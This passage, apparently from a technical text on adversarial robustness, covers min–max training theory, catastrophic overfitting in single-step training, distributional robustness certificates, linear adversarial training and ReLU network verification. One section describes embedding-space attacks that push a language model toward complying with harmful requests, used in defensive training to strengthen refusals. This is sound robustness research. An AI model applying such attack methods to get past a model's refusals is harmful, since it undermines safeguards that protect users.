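for some constant $c$, so the gradient can vanish only at a global minimum, and gradient descent then converges at a linear rate. One might hope for the same in min–max problems. *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (2026) shows that conditions of this kind are not enough there.

Strong concavity of the inner problem is enough for a useful result. It means that the loss, as a function of $\delta$, curves downwards by at least a fixed amount $\mu>0$ in every direction. There is then exactly one maximiser, gradient ascent finds it quickly, and it moves continuously with $\theta$. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, show that the gradient of $\phi$ then changes by at most

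$$L_{\theta\theta}+\frac{L_{\theta\delta}L_{\delta\theta}}{\mu}$$

times the change in $\theta$. The constants bound how fast the gradient in the first subscript changes with the variable in the second. Stochastic gradient descent on $\phi$ then approaches a stationary point, and the average squared gradient shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps. If each inner problem is solved only to within some error, the bound stops shrinking at a level proportional to that error.

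A stationary point may still have a high robust loss. More importantly, a network's loss is not generally concave in $\delta$ on a norm ball, so the theorem does not cover ordinary adversarial training. Sinha and colleagues use earlier work on network verification to prove that the inner problem can be NP-hard for ReLU networks.

### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Most of the computation in PGD training is in the inner iterations, so many methods use only one. The simplest takes a single FGSM step from the clean image. This works for a while, but the network's accuracy under PGD can then collapse abruptly, often to near zero, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, also made Croce and Hein's ℓ1 training with SLIDE fail.

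The one-step attack leaves most of the ball unexamined. Let $s$ be the distance moved along the attack direction, and suppose the network has learned a loss of

$$0.1+8\,\frac s\varepsilon\Big(1-\frac s\varepsilon\Big).$$

FGSM jumps to $s=\varepsilon$, where the loss is 0.1, the same as on the clean image. PGD with steps of $\varepsilon/4$ reaches $s=\varepsilon/2$ after two iterations, where the loss is 2.1. Training on FGSM perturbations never penalises the high loss at $s=\varepsilon/2$, because it lowers the loss only at $s=\varepsilon$.

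The remedies attack different parts of the problem. You and Lee review many of them:

- FGSM-RS starts from a random point in the ball.
- N-FGSM uses stronger noise and omits the clipping.
- FGSM-CKPT tries several step lengths along the attack direction, which would detect the hump above.
- FGSM-GA adds a penalty when the gradients at a clean image and at a randomly perturbed copy point in different directions.
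- FGSM-PGI starts from the perturbation it stored for the same image in an earlier pass through the data.

Some of these methods save no time. Training ResNet-18 with FGSM-GA took 3.02 hours, longer than the 2.34 hours for ten-step PGD training. FGSM-PGI took 0.89 hours and matched PGD training's accuracy under AutoAttack (48.41% against 48.33%).

Larger budgets make one-step training harder, because the linear approximation has to hold over a longer distance. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained and tested at the same budget.

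| Training attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 67.42 | 43.34 | 25.79 | 12.94 |
| N-FGSM | 66.64 | 48.98 | 39.45 | 34.97 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 68.03 | 48.35 | 34.81 | 24.48 |

You and Lee saved each network at the point in training where it did best against PGD on validation images. These figures would therefore not show a collapse late in training, and the final FGSM-RS networks may have been much worse.

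Surprisingly, N-FGSM beats PGD training at the two largest budgets. This may be because You and Lee used PGD steps of 2/255, so ten iterations can move an entry by at most 20/255. That is enough to cross the whole interval at a budget of 8/255, but not at 12/255 or 16/255, where the intervals are 24/255 and 32/255 wide.

### FAST-BAT

FGSM training also ignores how the perturbation depends on the weights. Zhang and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with FAST-BAT, in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*. They replaced the inner problem with one that has an exact solution. Let $z$ be a starting perturbation and $w(\theta)$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation at $z$. The attack solves

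$$\delta^\star(\theta)=\arg\max_{p\in C}\Big\{\langle w(\theta),p-z\rangle-\frac\lambda2\|p-z\|_2^2\Big\}=P_C\big(z+w(\theta)/\lambda\big).$$

This is the proximal gradient step from the section on fixed-budget attacks, with step size $1/\lambda$. One projection gives the answer, and the formula also shows how the answer changes with $\theta$.

For an ℓ∞ budget the projection clips each entry. Let $F$ be the set of entries that clipping leaves alone. For these, $\delta_i^\star=z_i+w_i(\theta)/\lambda$, so the chain rule gives

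$$\frac{d}{d\theta}L(\theta;x+\delta^\star(\theta),y)=\nabla_\theta L+\frac1\lambda\sum_{i\in F}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\delta_i}\nabla_\theta w_i(\theta),$$

with the derivatives of $L$ taken at $\delta^\star$. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first term. If $z=0$, $w=(2,1)$, $\lambda=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.08$, the step proposes $(0.1,0.05)$ and clipping returns $(0.08,0.05)$. A small change in the weights can then move only the second entry, which is the only one that contributes to the sum.

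The extra term vanishes at an exact maximiser, because $\partial L/\partial\delta_i=0$ for every entry strictly between its limits. This agrees with Danskin's theorem. The term also vanishes almost everywhere for a sign step, because a small change in the weights does not change the sign of a non-zero derivative. The extra term therefore matters for an attack that is inexact but varies smoothly with the weights.

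Zhang and colleagues reported substantially better robustness than earlier fast methods, using neither a sign step nor an explicit penalty on the loss surface. The extra term requires mixed second derivatives, but software can compute their product with a vector with another backward pass.

### A quadratic upper bound on the loss

You and Lee left the attack alone and changed the loss in the weight update. Let $u=z(x)$ be the vector of scores on the clean image, $\Delta=z(x+\delta)-z(x)$ the change that the perturbation causes, $p$ the vector of label probabilities on the clean image, and $e_y$ the vector with a one at the correct label and zeros elsewhere. As a function of the scores, cross-entropy is convex, with gradient $p-e_y$ and second-derivative matrix

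$$H=\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top.$$

The absolute values in row $i$ of $H$ add up to $2p_i(1-p_i)$, which is at most $\tfrac12$, so no eigenvalue exceeds $\tfrac12$. The same holds at any other score vector. A second-order Taylor expansion around $u$ therefore gives

$$L(x+\delta)\le L(x)+\langle p-e_y,\Delta\rangle+\frac14\|\Delta\|_2^2.$$

The proof needs no assumption about the network, so it also holds for ReLU networks. The right-hand side is quadratic in the scores, not in $\delta$.

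Take two labels with scores $(2,0)$, where the first label is correct and the loss is 0.127. If an attack changes the scores to $(1,1)$, the loss rises to 0.693 and the bound is 0.865. If the scores move to $(3,-1)$, the loss falls to 0.018, but the bound is 0.389, which is still higher than the original loss. Training on the bound therefore discourages any large change in the scores, even one that lowers the loss.

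The static version of the method uses the bound throughout training. The decreasing version shifts linearly from the bound to the ordinary loss during training, because You and Lee found that the bound can lower clean accuracy too much. Each cell below gives clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training attack | Ordinary loss | Static bound | Decreasing bound |
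|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 84.32 / 43.34 | 71.13 / 38.48 | 72.90 / 39.31 |
| FGSM-CKPT | 90.02 / 37.22 | 87.63 / 41.53 | 88.56 / 39.85 |
| FGSM-GA | 82.93 / 45.75 | 79.75 / 47.33 | 81.83 / 46.74 |
| N-FGSM | 81.21 / 45.17 | 80.76 / 47.00 | 80.77 / 46.60 |
| FGSM-PGI | 81.48 / 48.41 | 80.45 / 48.35 | 81.56 / 48.58 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.53 / 48.33 | 80.24 / 49.91 | 82.78 / 49.02 |

The bound typically adds one or two points where it helps. It does little for FGSM-PGI, which already starts from good perturbations, and it makes FGSM-RS worse on both measures. You and Lee suggest that FGSM-RS supplies misleading perturbations and the bound then smooths the loss in the wrong places. PGD training took 2.64 hours with the bound and 2.34 hours without it.

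These gains are small compared with the variation in the results. With the same architecture, dataset and budget, N-FGSM with the ordinary loss scores 45.17% in the main comparison and 48.98% in the budget comparison above. That difference is about twice the gain from the static bound, although the bound helped N-FGSM in both comparisons. TRADES, an older defence that penalises differences between the clean and attacked outputs, reached 50.16%, slightly above every combination in the table, but took 3.50 hours.

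The inequality bounds the loss only at the perturbation the attack found. If the attack missed a worse perturbation, the loss at that perturbation can exceed the bound, so the inequality also doesn't guarantee robustness.

### Replacing the budget with a squared distance

Sinha and colleagues changed the inner problem so that the attack can find its true maximum. They removed the hard budget and charged the attacker for distance:

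$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;x)=\max_\delta\big\{L(\theta;x+\delta,y)-\gamma\|\delta\|_2^2\big\}.$$

Suppose the gradient of $L$ with respect to the input changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. Call the expression in braces $\psi(\delta)$. The smoothness bound on $L$ and the expansion of the square give, for any two perturbations,

$$\psi(\delta')\le\psi(\delta)+\langle\nabla\psi(\delta),\delta'-\delta\rangle-\frac{2\gamma-\beta}2\|\delta'-\delta\|_2^2.$$

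If $2\gamma>\beta$, the penalty curves downwards more strongly than the loss can curve upwards, so $\psi$ is strongly concave with $\mu=2\gamma-\beta$. The attack then has a unique solution, and Danskin's theorem and the convergence result above both apply. Sinha and colleagues scale the distance differently in their general theorem, where the condition becomes $\gamma>\beta$.

The penalised loss is a familiar object in proximal theory. The Moreau envelope of a function $g$ is the smallest value of the problem that defines its proximal operator:

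$$e_tg(x)=\min_u\Big\{g(u)+\frac1{2t}\|u-x\|_2^2\Big\}.$$

Let $u=x+\delta$, $g=-L$ and $t=1/(2\gamma)$. Then $\phi_\gamma(\theta;x)=-e_t(-L)(x)$, and the attacked image is $\operatorname{prox}_{t(-L)}(x)$. The condition $2\gamma>\beta$ becomes $t<1/\beta$. In this range the envelope is differentiable, and the gradient of $\phi_\gamma$ with respect to the clean image is $2\gamma\delta^\star$, so the robust loss is steep at images where the perturbation $\delta^\star$ is large.

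A ReLU network may have no finite $\beta$, in which case no $\gamma$ is large enough. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which replaces the ReLU's corner with an exponential curve.

### Why the perturbations must be small

Strong concavity also limits how far the attacker goes. Comparing the gradient of $\psi$ at zero and at $\delta^\star$ gives

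$$\|\delta^\star\|_2\le\frac{\|\nabla L(x)\|_2}{2\gamma-\beta}.$$

For a one-entry loss $0.2\delta+10\delta^2$, the curvature is $\beta=20$ and the solution is $\delta^\star=0.2/(2\gamma-20)$. The perturbation is 0.01 at $\gamma=20$ and 0.1 at $\gamma=11$. At $\gamma=10$ there is no maximum, because the linear term grows without limit. On a real network, a defender who wants larger perturbations has to lower $\gamma$, and eventually the loss surface is too curved for the guarantee to hold.

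On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues set $\gamma$ to about 0.37, which is 0.04 times the average Euclidean norm of an image. The inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. With $\gamma$ half as large, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of them, and they describe the method in this regime as a heuristic like any other.

The test results fit this. All the networks classified at least 99% of clean test images correctly. The penalised network was more robust than networks trained with FGSM or PGD under small PGD attacks, but less robust under large ones, particularly in ℓ∞. These comparisons date from 2017 and use an easy dataset, so they are useful mainly as a check on the theory.

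### The certificate

The penalised loss also gives an upper bound on the damage from any attack of a given average size. Suppose that an attacker replaces $x$ by $x'$ and that the mean of $\|x'-x\|_2^2$ is at most $\rho$. Then for every $\gamma\ge0$,

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb E[L(x')]&=\mathbb E\big[L(x')-\gamma\|x'-x\|_2^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb E\|x'-x\|_2^2\\&\le\mathbb E[\phi_\gamma(\theta;x)]+\gamma\rho.\end{aligned}$$

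Sinha and colleagues state this for all data distributions within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the original. This distance measures the cost of moving whole images, rather than pixel mass within an image as in the previous section. By duality, the bound is exact for the best $\gamma$.

The budget is an average over images. With $\rho=0.25$, the attacker may move every image by 0.5, or move a quarter of them by 1 and leave the rest unchanged. The budget therefore allows any attack that stays within a fixed ℓ2 distance of 0.5 per image, along with many others.

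The certificate bounds the mean loss directly, and this implies a bound on accuracy because every misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least $\ln2$. A certified mean loss of 0.07 thus means that the attacker can make the network misclassify at most about 10% of images. The certificate gives no guarantee for any particular image.

The bound is valid only if the attack finds the true maximum in $\phi_\gamma$, which gradient ascent cannot guarantee on the few MNIST images where the problem was not strongly concave. As written, the bound also covers only the images used to compute it. Extending it to new images adds a statistical term that depends on the network's complexity. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that this term may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out of their plots.

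### The proximal step for squared ℓ∞

For ℓ∞ attackers, Sinha and colleagues use the penalty $\gamma\|\delta\|_\infty^2$. Strong concavity is then lost for every $\gamma$, because once one entry of $\delta$ sets the maximum, the others can move below it without changing the penalty, so it adds no curvature in those directions. Plain gradient steps also work badly, for the same reason as with the unsquared ℓ∞ norm in ProxLogBarrier.

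They therefore alternate a gradient step on the loss with a proximal step on the penalty. With step size $t$ and $v$ the perturbation after the gradient step, the proximal step solves

$$\min_p\;\frac12\|p-v\|_2^2+\gamma t\|p\|_\infty^2.$$

As with ALMA prox, we can introduce a ceiling $b$ on the magnitudes. For a fixed $b$, the best $p$ is $v$ clipped to $[-b,b]$. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

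$$\sum_i\max\{|v_i|-b,0\}=2\gamma t\,b.$$

Sort the magnitudes so that $u_1\ge u_2\ge\dots$ and suppose that $j$ of them exceed the ceiling. Then

$$b=\frac{u_1+\dots+u_j}{j+2\gamma t},$$

where $j$ is the largest number for which $u_j$ exceeds the resulting $b$. For $v=(0.8,-0.5,0.1)$ and $2\gamma t=2$, two entries exceed the ceiling, $b=1.3/4=0.325$, and the result is $(0.325,-0.325,0.1)$.

The formula in Sinha and colleagues' proposition gives 0.267 for this vector, which does not satisfy the equation. Their proof leads to the version above, so code should use that version. The proximal operator of the plain ℓ∞ norm clips off a fixed total and can return zero. With the squared penalty, the total clipped is proportional to the ceiling, so a non-zero $v$ never shrinks to zero in one step.

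### Robust accuracy and the choice of ball

The figures of around 50% on CIFAR-10 come from modest networks trained on the standard training set. Much larger networks that are also trained on generated images do better. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They extrapolated that robust accuracy would plateau near 90% with more scale. Human accuracy on the attacked images also levelled off near 90%, which they attributed to perturbations that make the original label wrong. Some of the remaining errors may therefore occur because the ℓ∞ ball contains images that the original label no longer fits.

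One objection to all of this training is that robustness within one norm ball may give little protection in another. Every perturbation with an ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm of at most 8/255 lies in the ℓ∞ ball of that radius, but larger ones may not. Perfect robustness at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore guarantees robustness only up to an ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm of 0.031, while the usual budgets for those norms are 0.5 and 12.

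Actual networks do better than this minimum, but their robustness still differs greatly between norms. In Croce and Hein's tests, networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks had low accuracy under ℓ1 attacks.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the differences in sparsity they found between attacks are the cause, since training a network on one pattern does not expose it to the others.

Liang and colleagues found the same problem in training with a perceptual distance, which its proponents had hoped would protect against unseen attacks. The perturbations used in this training were about as sparse as those of ℓ2 attacks, which may explain why networks trained on either kind had similar robustness. This evidence is correlational, since Liang and colleagues did not test the explanation by training on perturbations with controlled sparsity.

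The direct remedy is to train on several norm balls. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* tries a steepest ascent step in each of three norms at every inner iteration and keeps the one with the highest loss. In the table of ℓ1 results, the resulting network (MSD) did far better than the networks trained for ℓ∞ alone. The method still protects only against the norms included in training.

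Adversarial training sometimes makes a model robust to changes that were not part of the training. Sinha and colleagues trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart while their penalised attack perturbed the state of the system. With a pole twice as heavy, this controller kept the pole balanced for an average of 334 steps out of a possible 400, compared with 150 for a controller trained normally.

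### Language models and perturbed embeddings

A prompt consists of discrete tokens, so it can't be perturbed slightly the way an image can. But a language model first converts each token into a vector, its embedding, and a trainer can perturb the embeddings. The inner problem is to find perturbations $\delta_i$, each within a norm ball, that make the model start to comply with a harmful request. Projected gradient ascent solves this approximately. The weight update then trains the model to refuse despite the perturbations, while a second loss term preserves its ordinary answers.

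Embedding attacks are used in training because they need less compute. A search over tokens evaluates the model many times for every training example, while an embedding attack takes a few gradient steps. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) trained five models this way and found that they resisted several text attacks much better than before. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri et al., 2024) perturbed the hidden states in later layers instead of the embeddings.

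The choice of ball matters even more here. An attacker who rewrites a prompt replaces whole embeddings, which can move the input far outside a small ball around the original ones. In that case, no norm inequality relates robustness within the ball to robustness against rewritten prompts, so any link between them has to be shown empirically.

Dékány and colleagues (2025) tried to close this gap in *MixAT*. They rephrase the harmful request, then search for an embedding perturbation around the rephrased version, so training also covers balls centred on realistic attacks. In their tests, at least one attack in the suite succeeded on fewer than 20% of requests, compared with more than 50% for earlier defences. As with robust accuracy for images, adding a stronger attack can worsen this figure but not improve it.

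## Dual norms, linear models and certified bounds

Attacks on neural networks search for the worst perturbation and may miss it. If a model's score is linear in its input, the worst perturbation in a norm ball has an exact formula. The same formula lets a verifier prove that no perturbation in the ball changes a network's prediction.

### The conjugate of a norm ball

Let $B_\varepsilon$ be the ball of perturbations with $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$. By the definition of the convex conjugate,

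$$\iota_{B_\varepsilon}^*(w)=\sup_\delta\{\langle w,\delta\rangle-\iota_{B_\varepsilon}(\delta)\}=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\langle w,\delta\rangle=\varepsilon\max_{\|u\|\le1}\langle w,u\rangle=\varepsilon\|w\|_*.$$

Here $u=\delta/\varepsilon$. So if the score is $\langle w,x\rangle+b$, an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can raise it by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, or lower it by the same amount with the opposite perturbation. For $w=(3,-4)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$:

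| Budget | Dual norm of $w$ | Worst perturbation | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | 4 | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 |

Limiting pixels to their valid range can only reduce these values. If the first entry of the image is 0.95, it can rise by only 0.05, and the ℓ∞ attacker gains 0.15 + 0.4 = 0.55 instead of 0.7. A guarantee based on $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ is therefore valid even without accounting for the pixel range, though it may be pessimistic.

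Suppose the sign of the score decides between two labels and the clean image scores 0.6. The ℓ∞ attacker can push the score to −0.1 and change the label, but the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attackers can't. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary has size $0.6/\|w\|_*$, which is 0.086 in ℓ∞, 0.12 in ℓ2 and 0.15 in ℓ1. For a linear model, the calculation that gives the best attack also proves that no smaller perturbation reaches the boundary.

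### Adversarial training without an inner attack

Take $N$ training examples $(x^j,y^j)$ and a loss that is convex in the score. As $\delta$ moves through the ball, $\langle w,\delta\rangle$ takes every value from $-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ to $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the endpoints, so finding the worst-case loss for each example only requires evaluating the loss at these two values.

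Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, use this to remove the inner maximisation. For classification with labels $y^j=\pm1$ and a decreasing convex loss such as $h(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, the training problem becomes

$$\min_w\;\frac1N\sum_jh\big(y^j\langle w,x^j\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

For regression with squared error, let $r^j=y^j-\langle w,x^j\rangle$ be the prediction error on the clean input. Then the problem is

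$$\min_w\;\frac1N\sum_j\big(|r^j|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2.$$

Both problems are convex in the weights. With an ℓ∞ adversary, the worst-case loss includes the ℓ1 norm of $w$, which tends to set some weights to zero. The lasso, a standard regression method, does the same with a penalty $\lambda\|w\|_1$. With an ℓ2 adversary, the loss includes $\|w\|_2$ instead, and the result resembles ridge regression, which uses the penalty $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$.

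The resemblance is only partial. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, points out that the adversarial objective doesn't split into a loss plus a separate penalty on the weights. Expanding the square shows why:

$$\frac1N\sum_j(r^j)^2+2\varepsilon\|w\|_*\cdot\frac1N\sum_j|r^j|+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2.$$

In the middle term, the mean absolute error multiplies the norm. With $\varepsilon\|w\|_*=0.7$, the attack adds 3.29 to the squared error of an example whose error is 2, but only 0.63 when the error is 0.1. The lasso penalty is $\lambda\|w\|_1$ in both cases.

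In classification the dual norm is inside the loss, so its effect can almost vanish for examples with a large margin. At $\varepsilon\|w\|_*=0.7$, the adversary raises the logistic loss by 0.41 for an example on the decision boundary, but by only 0.00005 for one with a margin of 10. If some $w$ classifies every example correctly even under attack, scaling up $w$ drives the objective towards zero, so no finite minimiser exists. A ridge or lasso penalty would stop the weights from growing without bound.

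### A radius that does not depend on the noise

For regression, the form of the objective has a practical benefit. Near $w=0$, its first-order change is $\tfrac2N$ times

$$\varepsilon\|w\|_*\sum_j|y^j|-\Big\langle w,\sum_jy^jx^j\Big\rangle.$$

This is non-negative for every $w$ exactly when $\varepsilon\ge\|\sum_jy^jx^j\|/\sum_j|y^j|$, where the numerator uses the attacker's norm. Above that radius, the best model's output does not depend on the input. Doubling all the outputs $y^j$ leaves this threshold unchanged but doubles the corresponding threshold for $\lambda$ in the lasso.

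Ribeiro and colleagues use this to choose $\varepsilon$ without cross-validation. They replace the outputs with random Gaussian noise, compute the ratio many times, and set $\varepsilon$ to the 95th percentile. A model trained on pure noise then gets zero weights about 95% of the time. Their bound on prediction error assumes that $\varepsilon$ is more than three times the ratio for the actual noise. They drop the factor of 3 because a smaller $\varepsilon$ worked better in practice, so the bound doesn't strictly cover the default they recommend.

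### Solvers for the linear problem

FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for a linear model under an ℓ∞ budget, so further PGD iterations add nothing. The remaining difficulty is optimizing the weights, because $\|w\|_1$ is not differentiable where a weight is zero. Subgradient descent on a non-smooth convex function has a guaranteed error of order $1/\sqrt k$ after $k$ iterations.

For classification, Ribeiro and colleagues remove the kinks with one extra variable $s$ and a fixed scale $\rho>0$:

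$$\min_{w,s}\;\frac1N\sum_jh\big(y^j\langle w,x^j\rangle-\rho s\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\rho s\ge\varepsilon\|w\|_*.$$

Since $h$ is decreasing, the minimiser makes $\rho s$ as small as the constraint allows, which recovers the original problem. The objective is now smooth, and an indicator function can encode the constraint, so projected gradient descent applies. Its error shrinks like $1/k$, or like $1/k^2$ with acceleration.

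For an ℓ∞ adversary, projecting a point $(\tilde w,\tilde s)$ that violates the constraint soft-thresholds the weights by $\varepsilon\lambda$ and raises $\tilde s$ by $\rho\lambda$. The multiplier $\lambda$ solves

$$\varepsilon\sum_i\max\{|\tilde w_i|-\varepsilon\lambda,0\}=\rho(\tilde s+\rho\lambda),$$

which takes one sort, as in the ℓ1-ball projection. With $\tilde w=(3,-4)$, $\tilde s=0$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\rho=1$, the equation gives $\lambda=0.686$, and the projection is $w=(2.931,-3.931)$, $s=0.686$. The equation printed in the paper's proposition lacks a factor of $\rho/\varepsilon$ on the right and would give $s=5.83$. That point satisfies the constraint but is far from the nearest one. The paper's appendix derives the correct version.

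Regression needs a different method, because the product of $|r^j|$ and $\|w\|_*$ stays non-smooth even with the extra variable. Ribeiro and colleagues use an identity for positive numbers $a_t$:

$$\Big(\sum_ta_t\Big)^2=\min_\eta\sum_t\frac{a_t^2}{\eta_t}\quad\text{over }\eta_t>0,\ \sum_t\eta_t=1.$$

The minimum is at $\eta_t=a_t/\sum_sa_s$. For $a=(2,0.7)$, the shares $\eta_t$ are 0.741 and 0.259, and both sides of the identity equal 7.29. Applying the identity to each training example, with $a_0=|r^j|$ and $a_i=\varepsilon|w_i|$, turns the objective into a weighted sum of squares. The algorithm alternates between solving this weighted ridge regression for $w$ and recomputing the shares. A small constant prevents division by zero when a weight or an error is zero.

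In their tests, solving each ridge problem approximately with the conjugate gradient method brought the objective within $10^{-10}$ of its minimum in 100 iterations. Plain gradient descent on the original objective was still $10^{-6}$ away after 10,000 iterations.

Their largest example predicts a trait of 504 wheat lines from 55,067 genetic markers. Their solver took less than five minutes, while CVXPY, a general package for convex problems, did not converge in a day. The gap was narrower on smaller problems. With 30,000 parameters, their solver took 42 seconds, while CVXPY took 165 seconds with its default solver and 100 seconds with a commercial one.

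The next table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the output that the model explains. A negative value means the model predicts worse than a constant would. The attacked columns use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 at test time.

| Dataset | Adversarial, clean | Lasso, clean | Adversarial, attacked | Lasso, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.18 | −0.37 |
| Diabetes | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
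| Diamonds | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| House sales | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Pollution | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| US crime | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Wine | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

On clean data, adversarial training with the default radius never beats the cross-validated lasso here, but it comes within 0.05 without tuning. Its advantage under attack is unsurprising, since cross-validation chose the lasso's penalty for clean accuracy. This advantage is only 0.03 to 0.04 on diamonds and house sales.

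### Certificates for networks

A network's scores are not linear in the input, but a verifier can bound them by functions that are. Suppose that for each wrong label $k$ it finds a number $c_k$ and a vector $a_k$ with

$$z_y(x+\delta)-z_k(x+\delta)\ge c_k+\langle a_k,\delta\rangle\quad\text{for every }\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon.$$

The right-hand side is at least $c_k-\varepsilon\|a_k\|_*$. If this lower bound is positive for every wrong label, no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction. The inequality then certifies that single image, whereas Sinha and colleagues' certificate bounds an average loss.

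To find such a bound for a ReLU network, the verifier first needs limits $l\le p\le u$ on the input $p$ of each neuron. If $l\ge0$ or $u\le0$, the neuron is linear over the whole range. Otherwise two straight lines enclose it:

$$\alpha p\;\le\;\max\{p,0\}\;\le\;\frac{u(p-l)}{u-l},\qquad0\le\alpha\le1.$$

The verifier works backward from the output, replacing each neuron with the lower line if its coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative. When it reaches the input, the resulting expression is linear in $\delta$. The limits $l$ and $u$ come from applying the same procedure, or a cruder one, to the earlier layers.

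A small network shows how much this can lose. Two hidden neurons both receive $p=3\delta_1-4\delta_2$, and the correct label's lead is $0.3+\max\{p,0\}-\max\{p,0\}$. The neurons cancel, so the lead is always 0.3, but the method bounds them separately. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, $p$ lies between −0.7 and 0.7, and the upper line is $(p+0.7)/2$. Choosing $\alpha=0$ gives the bound $-0.05-p/2$, which can be as low as −0.4. Choosing $\alpha=\tfrac12$ cancels the slope and gives −0.05, the best bound these lines allow, but it is negative and so does not certify the label. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the range narrows to ±0.5 and the same $\alpha$ gives 0.05, which proves that the label is safe.

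### What an attack cannot prove

An attack that changes the label proves that a harmful perturbation exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the image is robust, because a better one might succeed. A failed certificate doesn't prove that a harmful perturbation exists. In the ℓ∞ example, the certificate fails even though no attack can succeed, so neither method settles whether the image is robust. Over a test set, the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

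Branch and bound can close the gap. It splits the problem on the sign of one neuron's input and bounds each half separately. In the example, both neurons are linear when $p\ge0$ and when $p\le0$, so the bound on each half is exactly 0.3, which completes the proof. A verifier that keeps splitting eventually decides every case, but the number of cases can double with each neuron it splits on. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) cites a proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all of them.

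### Cutting the network between layers

Each split needs new bounds, and the tighter they are, the fewer further splits are needed. The standard relaxation lets the input and output of an undecided neuron lie anywhere in the triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$. Minimising the lead over all these triangles is a linear programme, whose optimum in the ℓ∞ example is −0.05. General solvers can find the optimum but are slow on networks with thousands of neurons.

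Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, cut the network into pieces. Each vector $p_k$ of neuron inputs gets two copies. One copy, $p_k^A$, is the output of the piece before the cut, and the other, $p_k^B$, is the input of the piece after it. A multiplier $\mu_k$ puts a price on their disagreement:

$$q(\mu)=\min\Big\{\text{lead}+\sum_k\langle\mu_k,p_k^B-p_k^A\rangle\Big\}.$$

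The minimum runs over each piece separately. In an actual forward pass of the network, the copies agree and the extra terms vanish, so $q(\mu)$ never exceeds the true smallest lead. Every choice of $\mu$ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time.

The first piece minimises a linear function over the norm ball, so the dual norm gives its value. The later pieces minimise a linear function over a triangle for each undecided neuron. The minimum is at a corner, so each of these neurons needs three evaluations. With $\mu=(0,0)$ in the example, the first neuron contributes 0 and the second −0.7, for a total of −0.4. With $\mu=(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, the second neuron contributes −0.35, the other terms are zero, and the bound reaches its best value of −0.05.

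Bunel and colleagues maximise $q$ in two ways. One is supergradient ascent, the counterpart of subgradient descent for a concave function, which moves $\mu$ along the disagreement $p^B-p^A$. The other is a proximal method:

$$\mu^{t+1}=\arg\max_\mu\Big\{q(\mu)-\frac\eta2\|\mu-\mu^t\|_2^2\Big\}.$$

This step is equivalent to adding $\frac1{2\eta}\|p^B-p^A\|_2^2$ to the inner minimisation and then increasing $\mu$ by $(p^B-p^A)/\eta$. The quadratic term couples the two copies, so the pieces no longer separate. Bunel and colleagues therefore use Frank–Wolfe steps, whose linear subproblems are the same corner evaluations as before, and compute the best step length from a formula. They allow only two passes over the layers per proximal step, so the step is inexact, but evaluating $q$ at the resulting multipliers still gives a valid bound.

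They tested the bounds inside branch and bound on three CIFAR-10 networks, with a one-hour limit per property. Each cell gives the average time in seconds and the share of properties that timed out.

| Bounding method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, a commercial solver | 1,589 / 10.6% | 2,912 / 50.7% | 3,007 / 54.0% |
| Earlier dual method (Dvijotham et al.) | 427 / 6.5% | 1,049 / 20.0% | 509 / 9.6% |
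| Decomposition, supergradient | 377 / 5.8% | 920 / 18.0% | 390 / 7.2% |
| Decomposition, proximal | 369 / 5.8% | 891 / 18.0% | 385 / 6.8% |

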